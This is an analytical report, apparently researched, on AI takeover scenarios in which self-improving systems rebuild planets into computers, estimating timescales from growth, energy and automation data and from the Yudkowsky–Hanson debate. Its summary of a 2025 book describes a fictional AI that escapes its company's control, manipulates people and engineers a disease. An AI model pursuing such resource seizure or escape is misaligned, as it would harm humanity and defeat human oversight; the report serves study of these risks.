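# Rapid conversion of the world into computing matter after an intelligence explosion: scenarios, timescales and the value of delay

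## What the scenario claims and how its speed is calculated

Some writers on artificial intelligence expect that machines able to improve their own design would soon rebuild the matter around them into computers, factories and energy collectors. This scenario combines an intelligence explosion with computronium. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, so that capability rises much faster than it does under human research. Computronium is matter arranged to compute as well as that amount of matter can. After the explosion, the resulting systems rebuild whatever they can reach, including living things, the Earth's crust and other planets. This report calls the physical rebuilding the conversion, and the whole period from the explosion to large-scale conversion the transition. Nobody has built any of these machines, and versions of the scenario differ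 greatly in what gets rebuilt and how long it takes.

### Where the two ideas come from

In 1991 Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described "programmable matter", a mass of small computing elements spread through space, each exchanging signals only with its neighbours. Computronium was originally the name for a material of this kind, which one could program to simulate almost any object, and the idea did not involve converting planets. In *Crystalline Computation*, Margolus (1998) expected the most powerful general-purpose computers of the distant future to be large crystals of identical elements, with all the irregularity in the program. He reckoned that if the elements were the size of molecules, a small chunk would have more memory and processing power than all the computers in the world at that time.

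In November 1998 a correspondent on an internet mailing list was already using the word in the wider sense, to mean optimised computing matter in general. He asked where it came from, and Leitl (1998) pointed him to Margolus's paper. The wider sense is now the usual one in writing about AI. Nobody has worked out the best arrangement of a kilogram of matter for computing, so the word refers to a limit rather than a material that anyone knows how to make.

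The argument for an intelligence explosion is older. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later writers usually date to 1965, the statistician Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought this more likely than not within the twentieth century. He opened the article by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But he attached a condition that people often omit when they quote him, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

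The word "singularity" has a separate history. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress approaching a singularity, beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) tied the word firmly to superhuman intelligence, following Vinge's opinion piece of ten years earlier. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not ended as of 2026.

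*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) distinguishes several uses of the word "singularity". Some people use it for any accelerating change with unpredictable results, and others for a literal divergence to infinity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, gave a version of the second in 1996. If computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and the designers themselves run on the new computers, then the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and speed becomes infinite within four years. Physical law rules out infinite speed but allows very large increases before the limit, and Chalmers thought it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near that limit. He used "singularity" only for Good's mechanism, which this report calls an "intelligence explosion".

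### Four claims, each of which can fail

The philosopher Chalmers also restated Good's paragraph as an argument with separate premises, each of which an opponent can deny. The premises are that there will be AI at the human level, that people or machines will extend it to AI more intelligent than any human, and that this AI will then improve itself, generation by generation, into superintelligence. He defines superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

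The amplification step depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligence. If every generation is 10% more capable than its maker, 49 generations multiply capability more than a hundredfold. If the gains instead halve each time (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the total improvement never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow, and there is no intelligence explosion. Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, though he still found proportionality plausible.

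He uses "soon after" to mean within decades. He says that "within years" would not be unreasonable, but the argument he defends does not depend on it, and someone can accept every premise without being committed to an explosion that takes weeks.

Superintelligence by itself rebuilds nothing. The scenario needs four claims:

1. AI improves very fast once AI systems do the improving.
2. It gains the means to rebuild matter on a large scale.
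3. It has a reason to do so.
4. Nothing stops it.

If the assumption about speed is wrong, AI might take sixty years to go from human level to far beyond it (how fast AI could improve itself is a separate dispute). Robot factories might still spread, and some system might still have goals that require the material. But people would have decades to see the conversion coming, and the process would look more like the history of industry than an explosion.

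An AI could instead lack the means to convert the world. Chalmers points out that a capacity that improves itself, such as programming, need not improve others, such as solving scientific problems or waging war. He expects them to be linked closely enough to make an explosion interesting, partly because a very good designer could design systems that have the abilities it lacks. This seems fair for mental abilities, but building also requires equipment. A program that proves theorems no human can prove still needs machines that dig, smelt and assemble, and if that equipment takes fifty years to build up, conversion takes at least fifty years.

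The standard argument for why a system would convert the world into computers is that more computing power would help it achieve its goal. Fox, in *Computronium*, an entry in a reference work for AI safety researchers, imagines a system whose only final goal is to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in pure mathematics. Such a system would turn all available mass into computers because more computers would improve its chance of finding a proof. Fox extends the point to many other goals, friendly to people or not, provided that extra computing helps with the goal and making the computers doesn't use up something the goal requires. A system whose only goal was to run one hospital well would meet neither condition. People might also want the conversion. Fox notes that it may be a good outcome under theories that value intelligence for its own sake, like that of the AI researcher Hugo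 de Garis.

The remaining claim is that nothing stops the explosion, and Vinge and Chalmers disagree about it. Vinge thought prevention was hopeless because each advance in automation gives such an economic or military advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. Cadets and staff at the West Point military academy told Chalmers much the same, agreeing that the US government would not block advanced AI because it would fear a foreign power building it. Chalmers still thought that if an explosion fails to happen, the most likely reason is motivation. People may decline to build the systems or prevent others from doing so, and the systems themselves may decline to build successors.

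Prevention fails if even one attempt succeeds, which favours Vinge's position. This advantage is weaker than it looks, because if the first very capable systems do not aim to go further, they may be able to hold back later ones that do.

As an illustration, if each of the four claims had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole scenario would have a 24% chance. The claims support one another to some degree, since an AI that is brilliant at design is more likely to find a quick way to build. Treating them as independent would therefore make the estimate too low.

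### What "the end of the world" can mean

Vinge writes in his abstract that "the human era will be ended". This is a claim about who directs events, and it leaves open who is still alive. The phrase covers at least three outcomes, which would be very different for the people living through them.

One possible outcome is that everyone dies because the machines use the places and materials that people need. Vinge lists extinction as a possibility and adds that it may not be the most frightening one. He imagined minds of roughly human ability serving as parts of larger systems, some of them so single-minded that today they would belong in a mental hospital.

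Another is survival in a different form. People might have their minds copied into computers (uploading) or replace their brains piece by piece. Engineering can't settle whether this counts as survival. If an upload is the same person as the original, a planet turned into computers could be full of the people who used to live on it, but if it is only a very good copy, those people are dead. For Chalmers, whether uploads are conscious and whether they are the same people as the originals are open philosophical questions that bear directly on what a singularity would be worth to us.

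In the last case, people survive and keep all or part of the Earth, but something else has the Sun and the other planets, and so most of the resources. The pre-transition world ends only in the sense that humanity becomes a small part of its own solar system.

The same construction project is compatible with all three endings. A cloud of solar collectors between the Sun and the Earth would kill nearly all life on Earth by blocking the light, unless its builders left a gap. They would lose less than one part in two billion of the Sun's output by leaving one, and whether they would do so depends on their motives. Evidence for rapid conversion is therefore not, by itself, evidence for extinction, and anyone asking what a year of delay is worth has to say which ending it would postpone.

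### Why computers would want planets and stars

Two physical limits explain the demand for matter and energy. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. This minimum is proportional to temperature, so a colder computer can do more per joule. Under the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a computer can perform at most about 6 × 10³³ elementary operations per second for each joule of energy it contains.

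Heat matters long before speed does. One watt pays for some 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures a second at room temperature, which is thirteen powers of ten below the Margolus–Levitin ceiling for a single joule. For any computer that erases information, then, the practical questions are how much power it can collect and how much heat it can get rid of. (Computing reversibly, without erasure, might avoid Landauer's cost in principle, but the machine would still have to clear out its errors, and that produces heat as well.)

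The Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, more than two billion times as much, and nearly all of it goes into empty space. A civilisation that wants to compute more will therefore quickly outgrow what Earth can supply, and the obvious next step is to capture more of the Sun's output. It will need matter to build the collectors, processors, memory and radiators.

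Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, estimates that a shell one centimetre thick, at the Earth's distance from the Sun, would have roughly the mass of the Earth. Wright, an astronomer, says he is working out the limits that physics allows and leaving engineering aside. A more realistic design is a Dyson swarm, made of many separate satellites that together collect much of a star's light. For comparison, humanity has put about a tenth of a square kilometre of solar panels into orbit.

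The classic end state is the Matrioshka brain, which Robert Bradbury proposed in 1997 and named after Russian nesting dolls. It consists of nested shells of computers around a star. The innermost shell takes its power from the star and runs hot. To avoid wasting energy, each shell farther out runs on the waste heat of the one inside it and is cooler, until the last is not much warmer than interstellar space.

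Wright found that for ideal computers the nesting gains nothing. His formula for the number of operations per second in a single complete sphere is

rate = (4/3) × L / (kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T*)

where L is the star's output, T the temperature of the sphere's outer surface, T* the temperature of the star and k Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The middle term is Landauer's limit applied to the whole star, the bracket is the usual efficiency of an ideal heat engine, and the 4/3 comes from the entropy that thermal radiation carries. Around the Sun, at 300 kelvin, the result is about 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ operations a second.

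Multiplying out the bracket shows that the rate is proportional to 1/T − 1/T*. If a hotter shell at temperature T₁ is added inside the first, the inner shell contributes 1/T₁ − 1/T* and the outer shell contributes 1/T − 1/T₁. T₁ cancels in the sum, so with ideal engines the total rate is the same as for the outer shell alone. With less efficient engines, adding the inner shell lowers the total rate.

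Bradbury's nested brain does better with crude computers, although people usually present it as the summit of computing. If the computers work so far above Landauer's limit that temperature hardly matters and only the power passing through them counts, each shell can reuse nearly all of the star's output. Five shells between 1,000 and 10 kelvin then extract about 3.6 times that output in useful work.

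Wright also finds that once a sphere catches most of the light, doubling its mass allows it to be larger and colder, but raises the rate of computation by only about 20%. Such a civilisation would therefore gain much less from a second planet's worth of collectors than from the first. It would have more reason to keep adding matter if it wanted storage rather than speed, because every stored bit needs some matter to hold it.

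### Two formulas for the speed of conversion

Most estimates of how long conversion would take come down to a growth calculation, an energy calculation or a mixture of the two.

The growth calculation starts from replicators. A replicator is a machine, or a set of machines taken together, that can build a copy of itself from available materials, and its doubling time is how long the stock of them needs to double. Then:

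growth time = log₂(final mass / starting mass) × doubling time

A self-copying industry with a starting mass of 10⁹ kilograms (a million tonnes) would have to grow by a factor of 3.3 × 10¹⁴ to equal the mass of Mercury, 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms. That is about 48 doublings, which would take four years at one doubling per month or 48 years at one per year.

Because of the logarithm, the answer depends only weakly on the masses. Starting with a thousand times less equipment adds only ten doublings, and converting the whole Earth instead of Mercury, some eighteen times the mass, adds about four. But the total time is proportional to the doubling time, so a disagreement between "months" and "decades" is nearly always a disagreement about the doubling time, even if the parties think they are arguing about something else.

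Growth of this kind is also hard to see until late. If the machines double every month, they will have used only about a thousandth of Mercury ten months before they use it all.

What the growth formula leaves out is whether the power exists to keep the doubling going. For that there is a second one:

energy floor = energy needed / power available

Dividing the energy a task needs by the power available gives the shortest possible time for the task, assuming no energy is wasted. Taking the whole Earth apart, by lifting all of its matter away against its own gravity, needs about 2.2 × 10³² joules. This would take some 40 million years using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, or about a week using the Sun's entire output.

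By the growth formula, a million tonnes of machines doubling every month would match the mass of the Earth in a little over four years. But the energy floor means the same machines would need tens of millions of years if they ran only on the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The longer figure applies because the doublings stop when the power runs short. The machines could finish in four years only if their power supply doubled along with their mass. For a project of this size, that means first collecting a good part of the Sun's light, with equipment made from some other body. Mercury is the usual candidate, and dismantling it would take far less energy.

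Converting only the surface would take far less energy. Suppose machines rework the top metre of all the land on Earth, and that this takes 15 million joules per kilogram of rock, about the energy needed to split silica into silicon and oxygen. The total is some 6 × 10²⁴ joules, or around one year of the sunlight reaching the Earth. Real machines would be less efficient and would have to shed their waste heat to avoid overheating, but no plausible correction for these limits would close the gap between one year for the surface and 40 million years for the whole planet.

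Converting a planet's surface is therefore a different task from converting the whole planet, and writers who speak of "turning the Earth into computers" often do not say which they mean. The top metre of the land is about one sixteen-millionth of the Earth's mass, but nearly everyone lives on it and nearly all food grows in it, so a process that went no deeper could still kill everyone. A forecast that the world will end in this way within a year or two must either be about the surface or explain how the process would first obtain as much power as a star produces.

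## A self-improving AI that overtakes the world within weeks

Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward the most sudden version of the scenario in 2008, in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson on a blog they both wrote for. He expected that at some point an AI system would make a jump in capability that was fast, taking "weeks or hours" rather than years or decades, and local, happening inside a single project while the rest of the world carried on at its old pace. The resulting system could quickly produce technology that would take people decades to develop, probably including molecular nanotechnology, though whether such machines can work is a separate dispute.

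Hanson also expects very fast growth one day, so the two of them disagreed less about "fast" than about "local".

### The scenario in the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the case for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which also calls for an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligent AI. The middle part of the book is a story in which a company called Galvanic trains a model called Sable and loses control of it. For a long time Sable still needs people to run power stations and make chips, so it works through money, persuasion and an engineered disease that leaves the survivors depending on AI for treatment and labour. Robots gradually take over more of the work. Late in the story, Sable works out how to make itself far more intelligent without changing its goals.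 It can then design microscopic machinery and no longer needs people.

In the rest of the story, power plants and factories spread across the planet until the main limit on their growth is how fast the Earth can lose heat, and the surface warms until the oceans boil. The Earth and the other solid planets become factories, solar panels, computers and probes to other stars. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident about this ending but not about the route to it, much as one can expect a strong chess program to beat an amateur without knowing which moves it will play.

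To raise the Earth's average surface temperature from 15 °C to 100 °C, the machines would have to release about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and at 100 °C it would radiate about 2.8 times as much heat as it does now. The extra power is around ten thousand times the 2 × 10¹³ watts humanity uses today, which means 13 to 14 doublings (fewer if extra water vapour traps a lot of heat). That would take a little over a year at one doubling a month, or four weeks if the power plants doubled every two days. Even at that power, warming all the seawater to boiling point would take at least 75 years, because it requires about 5 × 10²⁶ joules.

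People would die much earlier, since nine doublings of energy use would already warm the surface by about 6 °C before any feedbacks. But a jump in intelligence that takes weeks would produce the book's end state in weeks only if industry also doubled every few days.

### How returns on reinvestment decide the outcome

Yudkowsky gave the fullest argument for the jump in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). It treats intelligence as something one can invest, and goes roughly as follows:

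1. Some cognitive work goes into finding better ways to build minds, such as better algorithms or better chips.
2. Each improvement leaves more cognitive ability to spend on the next one.
3. Whether this takes off depends on how much further improvement each improvement buys.
4. The historical record gives no sign that these returns fall off steeply near the human level.
5. So a system that does its own research should get a long way past people before it levels off.

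He compares it to a nuclear pile, where the chain reaction grows only if each fission sets off, on average, more than one other fission.

Much depends on step 3. Suppose, for example, that an AI system's research ability takes twelve months to double at first, and that the improved system then works on the next doubling.

| Each doubling takes | The tenth doubling takes | All ten take | What happens |
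|---|---|---|---|
| 25% longer than the last | 7.5 years | 33 years | Growth fizzles |
| as long as the last | 1 year | 10 years | Growth stays exponential |
| 25% less time than the last | 27 days | 3.8 years | Growth runs away |

Ten doublings multiply ability about a thousandfold in every row. Where each gain leads to a smaller gain per year than the last, progress continues but keeps slowing. Where each gain leads to a larger one, all the doublings, however many there are, happen within four years. The calculated ability then becomes infinite, so in practice some limit that the calculation omits would restrict growth first.

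Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make the same point using an elasticity, the percentage by which the pace of discovery rises when the level of technology rises by 1%. If the elasticity is below 1, the growth rate falls over time. At exactly 1 growth is exponential, and above 1 the growth rate rises without extra outside input. The rows of the table correspond to elasticities of about 0.68, 1 and 1.42.

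A blow-up in weeks needs an elasticity well above 1 or a very fast start. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that a feedback loop of this kind should either flatline or blow up, because a gentle takeoff would require just the right rate of diminishing returns, and an elasticity of exactly 1 would be a coincidence. This is true in the very long run. But with an elasticity of 1.05, ten doublings take 8.6 years, compared with ten years under steady exponential growth, and people living through it would hardly notice the difference, even though growth would eventually run away.

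Yudkowsky's evidence for step 4 comes mostly from evolution and computing. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and built on much the same plan, and natural selection, a blind process, produced them in a few million years. Humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees, so the most recent improvements to the brain don't seem to have brought poor returns. Hanson instead attributes the difference to people's ability to share and accumulate culture, in which case the gain came from the group as much as from the brain.

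For computing, Yudkowsky relied on his 1996 idea that designers running on their own chips would speed up with every generation. But the number of human designers also had to grow. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors that puts the elasticity well below 1, meaning that steady progress has needed ever more researchers. AI could supply those researchers, so the record doesn't rule out an explosion, but it does make step 4 much weaker than Yudkowsky needs. He acknowledges in the 2013 paper that measuring returns is an open problem.

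### Where the weeks would have to come from

Even the runaway case in the table takes nearly four years, with most of the change in the last few months. The total time is always four times the length of the first doubling, so finishing in four weeks would require a first doubling of one week, far faster than human researchers work. An explosion within weeks therefore needs some event that moves research from human speed to machine speed in a single step.

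AI research is most likely to speed up suddenly when AI takes over the last of the work that people still do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how Anthropic ran into Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that says speeding up one part of a process leaves the next slowest part as the constraint. As Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote more of the code, human review became that constraint. If AI did 90% of the research instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go at most ten times faster. At 99% the limit is a hundred times, and at 100% there is no limit of this kind. Most of the speed-up therefore comes from automating the final few per cent, so a company could go from fast to extremely fast after what looks from the outside like a minor upgrade.

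This is a better argument for suddenness than any based on the shape of the growth curve, but it assumes that the last few per cent of research is automated quickly. If that remainder includes the hardest parts, such as judging which ideas are worth trying, automating it could take years, and the acceleration would be spread over those years.

The time an AI system takes to produce a better successor also limits the speed of an intelligence explosion. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the generation time and shows that its importance is easy to miss in the usual equations, because they treat improvement as continuous. If improvement comes in separate steps, ability can become infinite in a finite time only if the steps get shorter fast enough for their total length to be finite. Steps that halve each time, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 example, meet this condition,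 but steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on don't, because their sum grows without limit. If there is a minimum length for a step, ability stays finite at every date, however much each step adds.

Growth doesn't have to become infinite to be catastrophic, and Ord finds that self-improvement in steps of fixed length can still produce growth much faster than exponential. But a fixed step length also fixes the number of steps in a given month. He estimates that one loop of improvement takes anywhere from decades (for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips) through months (for a better way to do the long first stage of training) to seconds (for better software around an existing model). An explosion that takes hours has to rely on the shortest loops, and Ord expects those to run out of improvements soon if the underlying model stays the same. In the trajectory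 he finds plausible, growth at human speed gives way to a period of rising growth rates, then to steady exponential growth at machine speed, and finally to a plateau.

Yudkowsky's scenario could still unfold within weeks in two ways. One or two cycles of self-improvement might each bring a huge gain, or new algorithms might be so efficient that a full training run takes hours on existing chips. The second isn't absurd, since a child learns to speak from far less language than today's models need. Both would require breakthroughs that nobody can currently describe, and the measured trends provide little evidence about either.

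### Whether one project could outrun the rest of the world

Hanson objects to this scenario for reasons other than its speed. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he divided the human past into long periods of fairly steady growth. By his estimates, the hunting population doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy about every 900, and the industrial economy every 15. Each transition between periods made growth 60 to 250 times faster. Another transition of that size would make the world economy double every three weeks to three months.

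Hanson denies that one project would do this alone. Hunting and farming each went through roughly seven to nine doublings before the next way of life replaced them, and no single village or mill town took over the world when the change came, as other places copied the new methods. He expects the same of AI because he thinks ability comes mostly from a very large number of modest tools and pieces of knowledge, spread over many firms that buy from one another. A project that tried to reinvent all of it in-house would be like a country that cut itself off from trade.

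Yudkowsky replied that minds are different. Most of what separates a person from a chimpanzee is one design, and a machine with a good enough design could pick up the rest by reading. It could also copy itself instead of hiring. (Hanson's history is also less comforting than it sounds, because farmers often pushed hunters off their land instead of teaching them to farm.)

The dispute depends on the leader's doubling time and how long rivals take to reach the leader's current capability. Suppose that rivals are always six months behind. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as they are. With monthly doubling it is 64 times as capable, and with weekly doubling, 67 million times. So a short lead that is harmless today could become decisive just because progress sped up. More than 20 researchers make this point in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an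 Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026), and worry that even the prospect of such a lead could provoke an international conflict.

Hanson is right about a fast explosion only if the six-month lag shrinks along with the doubling time. The lag might shrink if rivals' own AI systems speed up too, or if staff change jobs and thieves steal models. But outsiders have much less to copy when a company keeps its newest system for internal use.

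Events since 2008 have partly supported both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Frontier AI has taken thousands of researchers and enormous amounts of computing hardware, at several companies with similar capabilities, rather than a small team with one brilliant idea. But the successful systems are general models that acquired most of their knowledge from data, and few people in 2008 would have said that Hanson's view described such systems.

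### Experiments, chips and physical tests

Cunningham and colleagues list inputs that could limit the self-improvement loop, including human judgement, data, and computing power for training, experiments and running the AI researchers themselves. By one estimate they cite, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only about 10% for the final training runs of its products. If a million AI researchers arrived tomorrow and the number of chips stayed the same, most of the researchers would have to wait to run their experiments.

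Progress also stops quickly if AI improves only part of the process. If training has two stages that cost the same and AI makes one almost free, training as a whole becomes at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such bottlenecks to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI can help with the other stage. They also cite evidence that many improvements in algorithms help only at large scale. If so, further progress in algorithms will eventually require more hardware, whether people or AI invent them.

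*Lossy self-improvement*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, predicts that models will become central to their own development, but that waste and repetition will increase as a company adds agents and computing power. In hindsight, progress will therefore look more like a straight line than an exponential. This fits what happens in large human organisations, but the forecast is based on experience and gives no measured rate of loss.

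Defenders of a fast explosion reply that a better researcher needs fewer experiments, because it chooses them well and learns more from each. Yudkowsky once claimed that an ideal reasoner would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a video of a falling apple. It would still need measurements to rule out the alternatives, but among human scientists, too, good ones waste fewer experiments than bad ones. They add that experiments take less time as algorithms improve. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, fell by a factor of 700 by 2026, so a laboratory can now run hundreds of experiments of that size in the time one used to take.

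Whether this is enough depends on how well extra thinking can substitute for extra computing power in AI research, which nobody knows. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it in 2025 from changes in relative prices, but Cunningham and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed economic reply. Its model adds the loop in which higher output pays for more research, and lets progress in one field help others. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. This result holds despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough. It seriously challenges the view that bottlenecks make an explosion impossible, but six years is much longer than the weeks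 this scenario requires, and Ord's point about generation time applies to the singularity itself.

Physical work is a harder obstacle than any of these. An advanced chip takes about three months to manufacture, and cells grow at their own speed. Simulation can replace some tests, and a very good designer could choose designs that tolerate mistakes. One can still expect a software explosion to take a month and the first new factories to take a year. Since conversion consists of building things, the 2008 figure of "weeks" is most plausible for the part of the scenario that happens inside computers.

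### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

For most of its history, there was almost no data on this argument. Some now exists, but much of it comes from the companies whose products it describes.

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has made the main estimates of how fast AI could progress through software improvements alone, with the stock of chips held constant. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden guess that, once AI can do all AI research, there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. They acknowledge that their inputs are very uncertain. Even ten years of progress in one would be slower than what Yudkowsky described. Forethought's broader paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes decades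 of scientific and technological development compressed into "years or months".

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, and multiply three quantities:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of better algorithms on capability

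If the product of the three quantities is greater than 1, progress accelerates even without more staff or chips. The first quantity is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. The third is estimated at about 6.5. For progress to accelerate, the second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

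The actual figure appears to be lower. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. In a survey Anthropic published, its engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive, which is 9% a point, compounded. They would have had to report roughly a tenfold gain to reach the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and there is good reason to distrust such reports. In a randomised trial run in early 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up. The tools have improved a great deal since. But the 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was probably rising, so the latest points could be worth more. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) describes the calibration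 as "very loose", and the two authors who wrote the note say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Ord warns more generally that whether growth eventually explodes depends on the whole future course of the returns, so measurements over a short period can neither confirm nor exclude it.

The companies' own figures show AI taking over a fast-growing share of the work:

- The share of Anthropic's approved code that AI writes rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, as Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports.
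- Anthropic says AI did 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, compared with 1% five months earlier.
- OpenAI says its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days.
- OpenAI also says the share of its research computing that goes to running AI for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months.

AI systems have also improved on set tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the test fifteen months later. In Anthropic's own comparison of research decisions, its model Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, against 50% for the company's 2025 models. This second result matters more than the volume of code, because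 people expected choosing what to try next to be the last part of research to be automated.

None of these numbers measures how much faster AI is improving. The 26% comes from Anthropic's index of AI-led research, which relies on ratings by the company's own models. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding in September 2026 that there had been no sustained twofold acceleration. By the same arithmetic, speed would double when the share reached half, which could happen soon if the share keeps rising at the rate of those five months.

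The September 2026 paper that GovAI lists treats the data as preliminary evidence that an explosion could compress years of progress into months or less. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, along with OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, all writing in a personal capacity. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level, a single developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people who work on frontier AI today. They write that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports that in one of their scenarios a year's advances happen within weeks. He also reports that they list limited computing power, diminishing returns and slow training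 runs among the things that could prevent it.

The idea of a year's AI progress in weeks now has the backing of people who run the research. It goes a long way towards Yudkowsky's claim but is still smaller, because it concerns progress in AI and does not involve a single machine overtaking the world. Cunningham and colleagues think the most likely near-term acceleration is limited to tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. An AI that had advanced quickly in those tasks would not automatically be good at running a mine.

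### How fast researchers expect progress to be

Experts disagree about all of this. At a workshop held in July 2025 by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the views discussed ranged from full automation of AI research, followed by rapid acceleration, to AI as one more software tool. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic, who co-wrote the September paper, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help.

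Forecasters outside the companies were more cautious in a METR pilot study in August 2025. The median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) gave an 8% chance. Much of the evidence above is more recent than these forecasts.

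The group AI Impacts ran a much larger survey in late 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, though only some of them saw any given question. One question described an argument that, if AI did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* reports that 53% thought this at least 50% likely. That slightly overstates the result, because the middle answer, "about even chance", covered everything from 41% to 60%. A researcher could also accept the whole argument and still dismiss a timescale of "weeks or hours".

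An earlier round, in 2022, included a more direct question about the time after human-level AI, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines vastly better than people at all professions would exist within two years of that point, the shortest period offered, and a 60% chance within thirty years.

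## Self-copying nanomachines that consume the biosphere

In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, microscopic machinery eventually lets the AI do without people. The fear that such machines might consume the biosphere is older and at first had little to do with AI. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described molecular nanotechnology, in which machines about the size of large molecules build things by positioning reactive molecules precisely. Some of these machines might be able to copy themselves. Drexler warned that artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything could outcompete real ones, spread through the air like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

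People in the field came to call this the gray goo problem, though the machines would not have to be gray or gooey. Drexler's point was that machines could outcompete all life on Earth and still be less interesting than crabgrass.

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was the first systematic attempt to quantify the danger. "Ecophagy" means eating an ecosystem. Freitas, then at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, assumes that the machines work and asks how fast physics would let them consume the biosphere. Drexler had feared a laboratory accident, but Freitas thinks machines this complicated would almost certainly have to be built on purpose.

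### Two hours, with nothing in the way

Freitas's calculation starts with the smallest replicator he considers plausible. It has about 70 million atoms and weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, roughly as much as the smallest living cells. Drexler had designed, on paper, a molecular arm that would perform a million operations a second. Freitas estimates that a machine with two such arms could copy itself in about 100 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria.

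For the end point, he puts the mass of all living things at 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, of which about 23% is carbon. The machines would consist largely of diamond-like carbon, so he takes their final mass to be 23% of the total, or 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. Then:

time = 100 seconds × ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ / 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 7,600 seconds

This is a little over two hours. Freitas uses the natural logarithm, instead of the log₂ in the usual formula for doubling, because he assumes that each part of a new machine starts working as soon as it is finished. A half-built copy then does half a machine's work, so growth is continuous, and the total mass grows by a factor of e (about 2.72) every 100 seconds instead of 2.

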